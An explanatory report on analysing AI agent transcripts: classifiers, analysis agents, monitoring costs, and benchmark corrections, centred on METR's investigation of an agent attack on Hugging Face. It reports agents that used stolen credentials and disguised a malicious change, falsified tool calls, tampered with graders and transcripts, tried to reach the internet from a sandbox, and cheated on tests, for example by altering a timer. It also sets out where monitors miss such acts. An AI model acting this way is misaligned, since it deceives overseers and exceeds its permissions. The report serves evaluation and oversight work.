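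Dubois and colleagues read some transcripts from a model that had scored unexpectedly low on a cybersecurity test and found that it was refusing parts of the work. They then searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals, but further reading showed that many others contained none of these words, because models differ in how they refuse. Searching for "not able" would presumably also return transcripts in which an agent was not able to connect to a server.

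Agents may also develop their own vocabulary. In July, they called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen an answer obtained by cheating, because they expected the grader to disqualify it. Nobody would think to search for that word before reading some of the messages. The investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project until their third visit, when they learned that it was an agent's name.

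A broad search pattern does little harm if there is a reliable way to check the matches. Most of the 1.2 million entries on the message board were fragments of files, which agents had cut up in many different ways. METR used deliberately loose patterns to group possible fragments, and had a program reassemble each group and try to decode it. This produced 4,489 complete files and 1,366 that were clearly damaged or incomplete. METR left another 918 doubtful groups uncategorised.

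METR used text patterns to search for "tripwires", small programs that agents left behind to report on the grader after they had submitted their answers. The patterns matched 351 entries, but METR expects most of them to be false alarms, because an agent could have set off its own tripwire by accident and the text of the message would look the same.

### Classifying with a model

A model classifier receives all or part of a transcript, with a written definition of the behaviour to look for. It returns a label or a score, usually with a reason. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to run twelve such searches over its full collection, each on a different subject, such as attacks on Hugging Face, attempts to deceive people, or attempts to warn them. The model went through every piece of every transcript, listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5.

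The definition of the behavior being searched for can affect the result more than the choice of model. Using a narrow definition, METR found that at least 20% of agents had a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches gave about 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the grading. Neither figure is wrong, though they might seem to conflict to a reader who saw only the percentages.

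The evaluator must also decide how much text to give the model at once. Dubois and colleagues note that models tend to miss things in the middle of long texts, so shorter pieces help, but a short piece may lack the context needed to interpret an action. They gave their refusal classifier whole transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. A classifier for cheating may also need the intended solution. Kirgis and colleagues recommend storing the grader's input, marking instructions and decision with each run, which would supply some of this context.

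Dubois and colleagues describe classifiers that started doing the task in a transcript instead of grading the transcript, refused to judge the content, or reported passages that were not there. Marking the transcript's boundaries clearly helps with the first problem, and requiring classifiers to cite the relevant lines helps with the last. When METR analyzed transcripts full of hacking, the model's safety filters against hacking interfered, and OpenAI had to give the investigators a version without those filters.

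When a behaviour is rare, a few mistakes can distort the result. The search for agents that considered warning a human produced ten hits, of which METR thinks between three and six were real. People could check ten hits, but checking was impractical when METR used a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to sort messages into 56 kinds of work. The model often confused attempts to tamper with transcripts and attempts to trick the grader directly, so METR merged the two groups in its charts.

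### Sending agents to investigate

Labels alone do not explain how an attack developed, so after each search METR had an analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others. The agent then went back to the surrounding transcripts and wrote up its conclusions. These agents often managed large trees of sub-agents, some of which read an entire transcript. The investigators received well over a thousand pages of analysis.

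METR found several errors in the analysis agents' work, some of them only after a while. One agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a figure. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third searched all the transcripts for anything interesting and found some real conflicts between agents, but many of its claims did not hold up. METR expects other errors remain.

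The analysis agents' tendency to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about was harder to correct for. One agent in the attack used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described the change as routine diagnostics. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, since the other agents on the board had approved the change and, for all the agent knew, the repository's owner might have approved it too. METR worries that its whole picture of the agents' reasoning may be too charitable as a result, and may also exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated they were.

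The most serious possibility is that the analysis agents deceived the investigators. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, where it cooperated with other agents on work it knew was unwanted. Reading thousands of messages about such cooperation might have made it more inclined to do the same. METR did not notice any lies, but it is not confident that it would have noticed them.

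An investigator who spot-checks a cited passage can find out whether it exists and whether the summary of it is fair, but not whether the analysis agent passed over worse ones. To find omissions, people have to read material that no agent recommended, and METR's staff did only a little of this. They read many messages and selected parts of many transcripts, but their analysis agents had usually pointed them to those parts.

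METR responds to these doubts that a similar investigation in the same time would have been "completely infeasible" without AI assistance. That seems right, since at the reading speed above, one person would need more than 30 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of only a million tokens each. METR also concedes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, and that it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

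The errors affect some findings more than others. The finding that agents falsified tool calls is fairly secure because anyone with the transcript can check the command and its impossible output. The finding that agents very rarely reasoned about hiding from people is much weaker because it relies on GPT-5.6 Sol having detected and reported every instance of such reasoning. It has some support from OpenAI's researchers, who told METR that their own monitoring for severe deception had found nothing notable so far, though that work was unfinished.

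METR ran twelve searches but had little time to read and use the analyses from three of them, which covered large joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security checks.

### Tools for searching transcripts

UK AISI's framework Inspect stores its logs in a structured form, and an open-source companion, Inspect Scout, searches them. *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, also from UK AISI, describes the basic unit, the scanner, as a function that turns part of a transcript into a readable result. A scanner can be a text pattern or a question that a model answers about the transcript. Scout comes with scanners for refusals, commands that call unavailable tools, and signs that a model has detected that it is being tested.

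AISI developed Scout with Meridian Labs. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that its AI testing centre, CAISI, also advised on the design. Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Scout*, lists several other sources of transcripts that the tool can use, including the coding agent Claude Code. Scout can process thousands of transcripts in parallel, split those too long for a model to read at once, and compare a scanner's results with labels from people. For a new question, Meridian Labs suggests reading some transcripts, then pasting one into a chat with a language model and asking what happened, before building a scanner.

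Docent, from the AI research organisation Transluce, does similar work. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains how a search can combine database queries with "reading steps", in which a model examines each transcript separately and a further step groups the answers. To find more runs like the invented spreadsheet case, an evaluator could first query the database for failed downloads. A reading step could check whether each run's final answer disclosed the failure, and another could sort the undisclosed failures by cause. The query gives the same result every time, while the reading steps depend on the model's judgement.

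An evaluator can also ask an analysis agent a broad question. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, the agent's report cites every run behind each claim. This makes invented findings easier to catch but does little to reveal omissions. Other parts of Docent help evaluators turn a vague term such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure for a model to follow, and let people record their own judgements of particular runs.

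The accuracy of a search with Scout or Docent depends on the model, the definition of what is being searched for, and the transcripts, so an evaluator has to measure it again when any of these changes.

### Checking a classifier against people

The basic method is to have people label a sample of transcripts and compare their labels with the classifier's. Besides recall, evaluators measure precision, the share of the classifier's flags that are correct. A common summary, the F1 score, combines them:

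F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Accuracy can be misleading when the behaviour being searched for is rare. If 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain misconduct, a classifier that never flags anything is 99% accurate but has a recall of zero.

Dubois and colleagues tested their refusal classifier on 400 labelled samples. It reached an F1 score of 0.998 on whether the agent had refused, and chose the correct category out of four 99.0% of the time. (The paper names GPT-5 as the classifier but credits the result to Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model was tested.) Agreement was close to perfect, but the question was easy. Refusals are fairly objective, which is why one researcher labelled the samples alone. For more subjective questions, such as whether an agent was deceptive, Dubois and colleagues recommend several labellers, ideally ones who do not know what the classifier decided.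 The team also used the results to improve its definition, then checked the new version on the same samples. An evaluator who does this needs fresh samples for the final measurement, because the new definition may fit the old ones too well.

METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) provides a harder test. It contains 10,919 agent transcripts from 21 models, of which people reviewed 2,690. It includes 103 cases of unprompted reward hacking, as well as examples of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than one can. METR found almost no natural examples of sandbagging, so it created them by instructing models to underperform or sabotage the task. The models often mentioned these instructions in their reasoning, so METR had another model edit out the mentions.

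METR measured how well various models separated bad runs from harmless ones. It set the threshold so that 5% of harmless runs would raise a false alarm, about as many as its staff could check during an evaluation. The best classifiers then caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

These results are useful, but the classifier can still raise many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 runs contained reward hacking, it would flag 87 of them and 495 harmless runs, so only about 15% of its flags would be correct. In a search as large as Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 24 million false alarms.

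Some of the missed cases were obvious. In one run, an agent that had to make a program faster altered the clock so that the scoring program would record a thousandth of the true time, and it described the trick in a code comment. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers. METR had made little effort to tune the instructions, and it thought that better instructions and stronger models would help. The models in that test are now old, but in July GPT-5.6 Sol still missed some of the falsified tool calls.

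Evaluators can plant examples of behaviour that is too rare to collect and measure how many the search finds. This recall figure applies only to cases like the planted ones, though, and METR says its own were often obvious. A sandbagging model could make the same mistakes as a weaker model. The sandbagging might then not show in any single transcript, and an evaluator would have to compare the model's results across many tasks.

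Repeating a search with the same or slightly different instructions shows how much the labels vary by chance, but it doesn't reveal mistakes the model makes every time. A second model is a better check because it may have different weaknesses, and people can concentrate on the transcripts where the two disagree. Dubois and colleagues warn that models sometimes favour their own writing, or that of similar models. In the July investigation, an OpenAI model judged the work of agents that ran on that same model and on another OpenAI model. A model from another company would have been more independent, though OpenAI might have hesitated to let a competitor's system read its models' raw reasoning.

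Two independent searches can also give a rough estimate of how many cases both missed. Suppose one finds 40 cases, the other finds 30, and 24 are the same. The second search found 24 of the first one's 40 cases, or 60%. If it found 60% of all cases, there are about 50 in total. The two searches together found 46, so both missed about 4. The true total is higher if both searches tend to miss the same cases.

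People can estimate missed cases more directly by reading a random sample of the transcripts that the classifier did not flag. METR's search found 96 transcripts with falsified tool calls, which left about 1,200 without a flag. If people had read 100 of these and found two more cases, that would suggest about 24 missed cases and a recall of 80%. If they had found none, there could still be as many as about 36 missed cases, because zero hits in 100 are compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. But reading 100 transcripts in full would take at least 5,000 hours if each were a million tokens long. Sampling shorter passages takes much less time, but it works poorly for falsified tool calls, because the preparation that reveals the falsification may come long before the false result.

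## What it costs to keep and read everything

Keeping and reading transcripts has four costs: storing the text, having a model read it, having people read it, and dealing with false alarms. These costs differ so much that reviewing every transcript can be cheap or impossible, depending on whether a model or people do the reading.

The estimates here are for a transcript of 3 million tokens, a plausible length for the July attack, since METR describes its transcripts as often many millions of tokens long. They assume that a token is about four bytes of text or three-quarters of an English word, a person reads 240 words a minute, and a working year has 1,800 hours. For model prices, they use the Anthropic list prices in *Insights Generator* (2026), a paper on tools that diagnose problems across many agent runs. Reading a million tokens costs $1 with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and $5 with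 the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has since released newer models, so these prices are only a guide.

| | One transcript | 1,300 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Storage as plain text | 12 megabytes | 16 gigabytes |
| One reading by the small model | $3 | $3,900 |
| One reading by the larger model | $15 | $19,500 |
| One reading by a person | 156 hours | 203,000 hours, or about 113 working years |

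### Storage

The text of all 1,300 transcripts would fit on a phone, but screenshots, downloaded files and copies of the container's disk can be much larger. If a scaffold sends the whole conversation to the model at every step, and the logging program saves each request in full, a run of 1,000 steps of equal length takes up about 500 times as much space as it needs to, and the 12 megabytes become 6 gigabytes. Saving only what is new at each step avoids this.

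Reconstructing missing data can be harder than storing it in the first place. OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct the missing timestamps for individual actions with the time and computing power available. A timestamp takes about 20 bytes, so recording 1,000 of them would have added about 20 kilobytes to a 12-megabyte transcript.

### Machine reading

METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 in API credits (prepaid use of a company's models) over six days. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although the total also covered experiments and the analysis of the message board. OpenAI provided the credits for free.

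At $5 per million tokens, $400,000 would pay for about 20 readings of the whole collection. The comparison is rough because METR used a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of the money paid for text that the model wrote, but it suggests that a single reading was a small part of the expense. The twelve searches alone required twelve readings.

OpenAI also limited how fast the investigators could use the model. At the initial limit of 40 million tokens a minute, one pass over 3.9 billion tokens takes about 98 minutes. OpenAI raised the limit to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third, at which a pass takes about 10 minutes. The bottleneck was then how fast people could read. At 500 words a page, one person would need about 35 hours to read a thousand pages of the analysis agents' reports. Three investigators working eight-hour days had 144 hours between them.

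Benchmark runs cost much less to analyse. *Insights Generator* compares five systems on sets of runs from two benchmarks. Depending on the system, an analysis cost $5 to $44 on average and took 15 to 48 minutes. The most expensive system cost about $17 per analysis on one benchmark and about $71 on the other, which had longer transcripts.

### Monitors compared with the agents they watch

Having a monitor as capable as the model it checks read every interaction could double the cost of running the model, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). That estimate is for user requests. For agents, the cost of monitoring relative to running the agent depends heavily on how often the monitor reads the same text.

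*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) calculates a monitor's cost as the tokens it reads and the tokens it writes, each multiplied by its price. The reading cost is proportional to the length of the run if the monitor reads each message once, but grows with the square of the number of steps if it rereads everything so far before each judgement. For 1,000 steps of 3,000 tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once reads 3 million tokens, and one that rereads everything reads 1.5 billion. At $5 per million tokens, reading once costs $15 and rereading costs about $7,500. Pramod and colleagues note that the gap is smaller in practice, partly because many monitors check only some of the messages.

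The agent also rereads its own history. If it rereads an average of 100,000 tokens before each of 1,000 steps, it reads 100 million tokens in total. Having a model read the finished transcript once adds only 3% to that total. The percentage added to the cost will be higher, because software can reuse earlier computation to make the agent's rereading cheaper, but it should still be well below 100%.

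A probe is much cheaper than either. It is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. Kramár and colleagues let a probe decide the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a production system that also uses a probe as its first stage. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) estimates that a monitor of this kind, built into an agent's own computation, would add about 0.02 milliseconds per step.

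Kramár and colleagues tested whether probes could detect requests for help with hacking, not misconduct by agents. Probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones until the researchers redesigned the probes, which is a concern for anyone who wants to use them on agent runs.

A probe also needs activations, which a transcript does not contain. If the model has 8,000 activations per token in the relevant layer and each takes two bytes, storing them for a run of 3 million tokens takes 48 gigabytes, compared with 12 megabytes for the text. For 1,300 runs of that size, the activations would take about 62 terabytes. So probes are best suited to live monitoring. To use one later, an evaluator would have to run the text through the same model again.

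### Staged review

Searching in stages saves money. With a cheap scan, a reading by a better model and a human check, the cost is

total = N × c₁ + N × f₁ × c₂ + N × f₁ × f₂ × c₃,

where N is the number of transcripts and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the costs per transcript of the scan, the model reading and the human check. The scan flags a share f₁ of all transcripts, and the model flags a share f₂ of those again.

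Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives realistic error rates for two such stages, which form a classifier that decides whether to block Claude Code's commands before they run. The first stage gives a quick yes or no, and it wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions. The second stage reasons about only the flagged actions, and it cut false alarms to 0.4%. But on a set of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user had authorised, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few actions, the true miss rate after both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

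Suppose these rates held for whole transcripts, which is a large assumption. An evaluator has 10,000 transcripts of 3 million tokens each, 10 of which contain misconduct. The small model scans the transcripts and the larger one does the second reading, at the prices above. A person paid $100 an hour then spends two hours checking the passages the larger model cites.

| Stage | Transcripts | Of which misconduct | Cost per transcript | Total |
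|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan by the small model | 10,000 | 10 | $3 | $30,000 |
| Reading by the larger model | 858 | about 9 | $15 | $12,870 |
| Check by a person | 48 | about 8 | $200 | $9,600 |

The review costs about $52,500. Having the larger model read everything would cost $150,000, and having people read everything would cost about $156 million.

Of the 48 transcripts that reach a person, 40 are false alarms, so more than 80% of the spending on human review goes to harmless runs. That share rises as misconduct gets rarer. If only one of the 10,000 transcripts contained misconduct, there would still be 40 false alarms, and they would account for about 98% of the cost of human review, which would be about $8,200 instead of $9,600. Without the second stage, people would have to review all 858 flagged transcripts. That would cost about $172,000 and find roughly one more case.

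Human checking is the cheapest stage here only because people check selected passages. Having them read the 48 transcripts in full would cost about $750,000, more than 90% of the total.

*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) discusses when a cheap first stage is worth having. With two stages, the first saves money if the share of cases it settles exceeds its cost divided by the cost of the second. The scan costs a fifth as much as the second reading, so it has to settle more than 20% of transcripts, and in the example it settles about 91%. With more stages, the test is whether the scan lowers the total cost. Under the two-stage rule, a case that the scan wrongly passes still counts as settled, so recall has to be measured too.

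How much a small model misses depends on the behaviour. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on simulated runs in which a user split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and on others in which the agent followed a malicious instruction hidden in a tool result. They measured how often a monitor rated a random harmful run as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Their monitors that read the whole conversation scored at least 90% on the split requests, even with a model of only 2 billion parameters. On the hidden instructions, the best of these monitors fell from 98% with a 27-billion-parameter model to 81% with the smallest.

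False alarms on single actions also add up over a long run. At a rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would set off four on average. If the alarms were independent, about 98% of harmless runs of this length would have at least one. This is tolerable in Claude Code because a false alarm usually leads to one retry. But a reviewer who opened every flagged transcript would open nearly all of them, so the evaluator needs a threshold for the run as a whole.

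Showing the monitor less also saves money. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's other text or the tool results. Anthropic withholds these mainly so that neither the agent nor hostile text from a website can influence the classifier towards a bad decision, and it found that including them made the classifier worse at catching unauthorised actions. But this would not work for the invented spreadsheet run. The classifier would receive the command to download the price list, but not the result showing that the download failed or the final answer that concealed the guesses.

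### The limits of human attention

The calculation also assumes that the person recognises misconduct every time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands during a coding task. The researchers replaced one of the commands awaiting approval with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

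Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had nothing at risk. Someone who spends two hours on a flagged transcript will also pay more attention than someone who must click "approve" to keep working. But the decline over a session is still relevant to a reviewer who goes through 40 false alarms to find eight real cases. False alarms may therefore cause reviewers to miss more real cases, as well as cost money.

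### Delay, confidentiality and security

Reading also takes time, and an agent may do something irreversible in the meantime. Pramod and colleagues give the example of stolen data, which its owner cannot take back. METR published its report 44 days after the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face, which took place on 13 July. Reading accounted for only part of that delay, since the investigators did not begin until the end of July and had to wait for fuller datasets.

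Confidentiality limits what reviewers can publish. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version because of intellectual property concerns, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures. Outsiders can still follow the argument, but they can't check the paraphrases against the original passages.

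Kirgis and colleagues expect companies and benchmark designers to raise two further objections to sharing transcripts, contamination and privacy. Contamination happens when later models get a test's answers from their training data or a web search. A high score is then weak evidence of skill, and the designers may have to write new tasks. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the transcripts.

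Privacy is a larger problem when agents do real work, because their transcripts can include emails, files and source code, some of it about people who have never used the agent. When Anthropic compared flagged Claude Code sessions with and without its classifier, it used only accounts whose users had agreed to the use of their data. This respects users' choices, but users who agree may differ from those who don't.

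Transcripts can also contain passwords and working attack methods. In one simulated run that Pramod and colleagues describe, an agent tricks employees into revealing their passwords, saves them in a file and later opens it, so the passwords appear in the transcript as a tool result. Transcripts of a hacking evaluation may contain complete instructions for breaking into real software. Outside attackers would want such an archive, and so might agents looking for a way to cheat on the same test.

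Evaluators are realistic targets for attackers. METR (2026) describes how an attacker got into one of its own systems, an app written largely by AI, after a fault switched off the login check and exposed the app to the internet. The attacker asked an agent in the app for the key to its model provider and used the key for three weeks. The credits consumed would have been worth about $600,000, more than the Hugging Face investigation used. An agent that prints a key during a run leaves a copy in the record, though the attacker didn't get this key from a stored transcript.

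Cancelling every key after a test is an easy precaution. Deleting keys from the transcript is harder to get right, because an investigator may need to know which stolen password an agent used and where. Replacing each secret with a unique label wherever it appears would let a reader trace the secret without being able to use it.

### Whether full review is affordable

Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that using the best models to read million-token transcripts repeatedly can be prohibitively expensive, and that an evaluator on a fixed budget might do better to run more tests. They reply that the model reading a transcript goes through it only a few times, whereas the agent processes its context at every step. They also argue that reading a few transcripts closely is more valuable than doing additional runs.

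This is convincing for a set of tests, but less so for everything a company's models do. In the example above, having a model read 1,300 long transcripts once costs $3,900 to $19,500, which is probably modest compared with the cost of running the agents. At $3 each, the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned would have cost about $1.4 billion to read. Most were presumably much shorter than 3 million tokens, but reviews on that scale still have to be shallow. Cost is also a stronger objection for outsiders, who may have to pay list prices if nobody gives them free credits.

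Sampling works well when the behaviour is common. If 10% of runs contain it, 29 random transcripts give a 95% chance of including at least one case, and the larger model can read them for $435. If the rate is 0.1%, the evaluator needs about 3,000 transcripts for the same chance, which would cost $45,000. The staged review of all 10,000 doesn't cost much more, and the sample might contain only one case.

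Evaluators can also reserve full readings for high-risk runs, such as those with internet access, disabled safeguards or a connection to systems that other agents use. Claude Code similarly uses a classifier that usually checks shell commands and web requests but skips edits inside the user's project and commands that only read or search files.

It is hard to know beforehand which runs are risky. The OpenAI agent that tried to reach the internet through a package server in May had an ordinary spreadsheet task and a sandbox without internet access, so selecting runs by task description would have missed it. Scanning every run for failed connections and unusual use of shared servers could have caught it, and because a scan costs a few dollars or less per transcript, there is little reason to exempt any test run.

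## What transcripts show that test scores hide

Besides catching attacks, evaluators read transcripts to check whether test scores are right. A score can be too high because the agent cheated, or too low because the task was broken. A score can also be correct but not reflect harm the agent did while reaching the right answer.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues found all of these problems in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). They tested nine models on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and used a language model to search the transcripts from four of the benchmarks. On a web research benchmark, they found eight cases where agents looked up the official answer online instead of working it out. On three benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed runs. In a customer-service test, some agents booked a flight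 with the wrong credit card. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a web benchmark typically gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's card details.

The 40% figure does not mean that the obstacles caused all those failures. Testing that would require restarting each run just before the obstacle, removing it, and seeing whether the agent succeeded. Kapoor and colleagues could not afford to do this.

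### The argument and its premises

The paper by Kirgis and colleagues makes the general case for reading transcripts. Its argument can be set out in five premises.

1. People rely on benchmark scores when they decide whether to release, fund or deploy an agent.
2. These decisions assume that the score reflects the agent's ability, that the ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent will work safely.
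3. Each of these assumptions has turned out to be false in documented cases.
4. A pass or a fail can look the same whether the assumptions are true or false.
5. The transcript contains the actions and reasoning that would show the difference.

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that credible evaluation requires log analysis, though they do not claim that log analysis is enough by itself.

Plenty of evidence supports the third premise. For example, a scoring bug in one set of software tasks led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, and researchers at Transluce raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software packages.

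The fourth premise is less secure, because a closer look at the result is sometimes enough. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs and automated tests check the fixes. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that the people who maintain the software would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass. They could judge this from the finished code, without a transcript. However, inspecting the result would not reveal that an agent had considered deceiving its evaluators or had copied a correct answer. The conclusion is therefore convincing about cheating and safety, but too strong about whether an agent's work is useful.

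### Scores that changed after someone looked

Kirgis and colleagues demonstrated their method on τ-Bench Airline, where agents handle requests from a simulated airline customer. They measured the share of tasks that an agent completes on all five attempts. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and for tasks where the more capable agents did relatively worse. Two language models then judged whether the failures were the agents' fault, and the researchers checked every task by hand.

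Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's written policy; in eight, the instructions were ambiguous; and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. The models passed an average of 10.4 of the 50 tasks, and 10 of those were among the 25 sound ones, so they almost never passed a faulty task.

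The search began with tasks that agents failed, so it was much more likely to find faults that lowered scores than faults that raised them. The true average could be below 40%. But a separate team at Amazon had already flagged 24 tasks in the same benchmark, and 20 of them were among the 25.

The transcripts also revealed a difference between two models that the scores did not, and it would matter to an airline choosing between them. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

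Kapoor and colleagues had found a more basic problem with the same benchmark. They tested several models using an agent from the benchmark's official code. This agent gives the model some worked examples before it starts. After spending $1,000, they searched the transcripts and found that the examples included tasks from the test itself. They threw out every result from that agent.

On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the grading program accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, this led to an underestimate of 17%. *Claude Code*, a page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, gives Claude Opus 4.5 an automatically graded score of 77.78%. If Kirgis and colleagues mean percentage points, the corrected score is about 95%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* recounts that an outside researcher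 reported the better result and the grading errors, and that the leaderboard's team spent three days validating them before declaring the benchmark solved.

Some corrections have lowered scores. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* describes an agent called ForgeCode that downloaded solutions from the internet and wrote them into its own instruction file. The organisers set the scores of those runs to zero. They now require a transcript for every passing run and plan to have an AI judge check them all for solutions obtained this way. This should catch scores that are too high but not those that are too low, because failing runs don't need a transcript, even when a capable agent failed because the task was broken.

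### Would better benchmarks be enough?

One of three objections Kirgis and colleagues consider is that evaluators should fix their tests instead of reading transcripts. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re checked Terminal-Bench 2.0 with automated tests and an AI judge and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Repairing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points. However, the order of the agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the old and new scores, so someone who only wanted to know which agent was best could have used the faulty version.

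Kirgis and colleagues reply that test designers cannot anticipate every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer and agents more capable. This is a good point, because designers have to find a loophole before they can close it, and transcripts are an obvious place to look. Better tests should leave less cheating for readers to find, but only reading more transcripts would show whether the fixes had worked. The stable ranking is also less reassuring when the problem is cheating, because models cheat at different rates.

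### Do only outcomes matter?

The next objection is that an agent that reaches the goal by an unexpected route has still shown that it can reach the goal. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, describes a case in which GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular software flaw to make a server stop responding. Instead, it sent the server an endless stream of random data until the server was overwhelmed. The case shows the objection's appeal, because an attacker who wanted the server to go down would not care which method the agent used.

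Kirgis and colleagues reply that a test is meant to predict what an agent will do elsewhere. GPT-4o's success is little evidence of whether it can exploit software flaws, the skill the test was meant to measure. CAISI found a similar problem on SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI's o3 looked up a later version of the software in which someone had already fixed the bug, something it couldn't do for a new bug.

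The reply is right about prediction, but it does not justify treating every shortcut as a plain failure. If a real attacker could use the same shortcut, an evaluator who records only a failure will underestimate the danger. It would be better to report honest successes and shortcut successes separately, which requires someone to tell them apart.

### Errors in the analysis itself

The remaining objection is that log analysis depends on AI judges, which also make mistakes. In the τ-Bench study, GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 tasks as faulty, but the researchers agreed on only 23. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33 and was right about 24. Both found more than 90% of the faulty tasks, but an evaluator would have discarded 12 sound tasks by trusting GPT-5, or nine by trusting Claude.

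Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out a long task, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent judge. They also have people check the results, which helps, but people disagree too. The researchers and the Amazon team reached the same verdict on only 41 of the 50 tasks.

These errors matter little for a finding that anyone can check, such as the leaked test questions, but they do matter for claims about how often something happens. Kapoor and colleagues checked samples of 31 to 49 flagged runs on three benchmarks and confirmed 87% to 100% of the flags. They did not measure how many cases their judge had missed, because missed cases are much harder to check for in long transcripts.

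### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) encountered cheating on a large scale when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, about two weeks before agents using that model took part in the Hugging Face attack. METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

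METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids to improve its score. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

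METR therefore calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model would have failed without cheating |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The other runs are representative |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Cheating shows the ability that the task is meant to measure |

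The way an evaluator scores cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take a person ten hours. It passes six honestly, fails six without cheating, and passes the other eight by cheating. Its success rate is 30% (6 of 20) if cheating counts as failure, 50% (6 of 12) if the evaluator discards the eight cheating attempts, and 70% (14 of 20) if cheating counts as success. The same 20 attempts would therefore put the model's time horizon below ten hours, at exactly ten hours, or above ten hours.

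METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. The highest is far outside the range that METR trusts its tasks to measure, since few of them are long enough to show where the model would start to fail. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than six working years. Discarding them probably also makes the model look too capable, because a model that cheats mainly when it is stuck would otherwise have failed many of those runs.

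Even the lowest figure could be too high, because any successful cheat that METR missed would count as an honest pass. It could also be too low, because perhaps the model could have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. METR believes that the software's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might score differently with other instructions.

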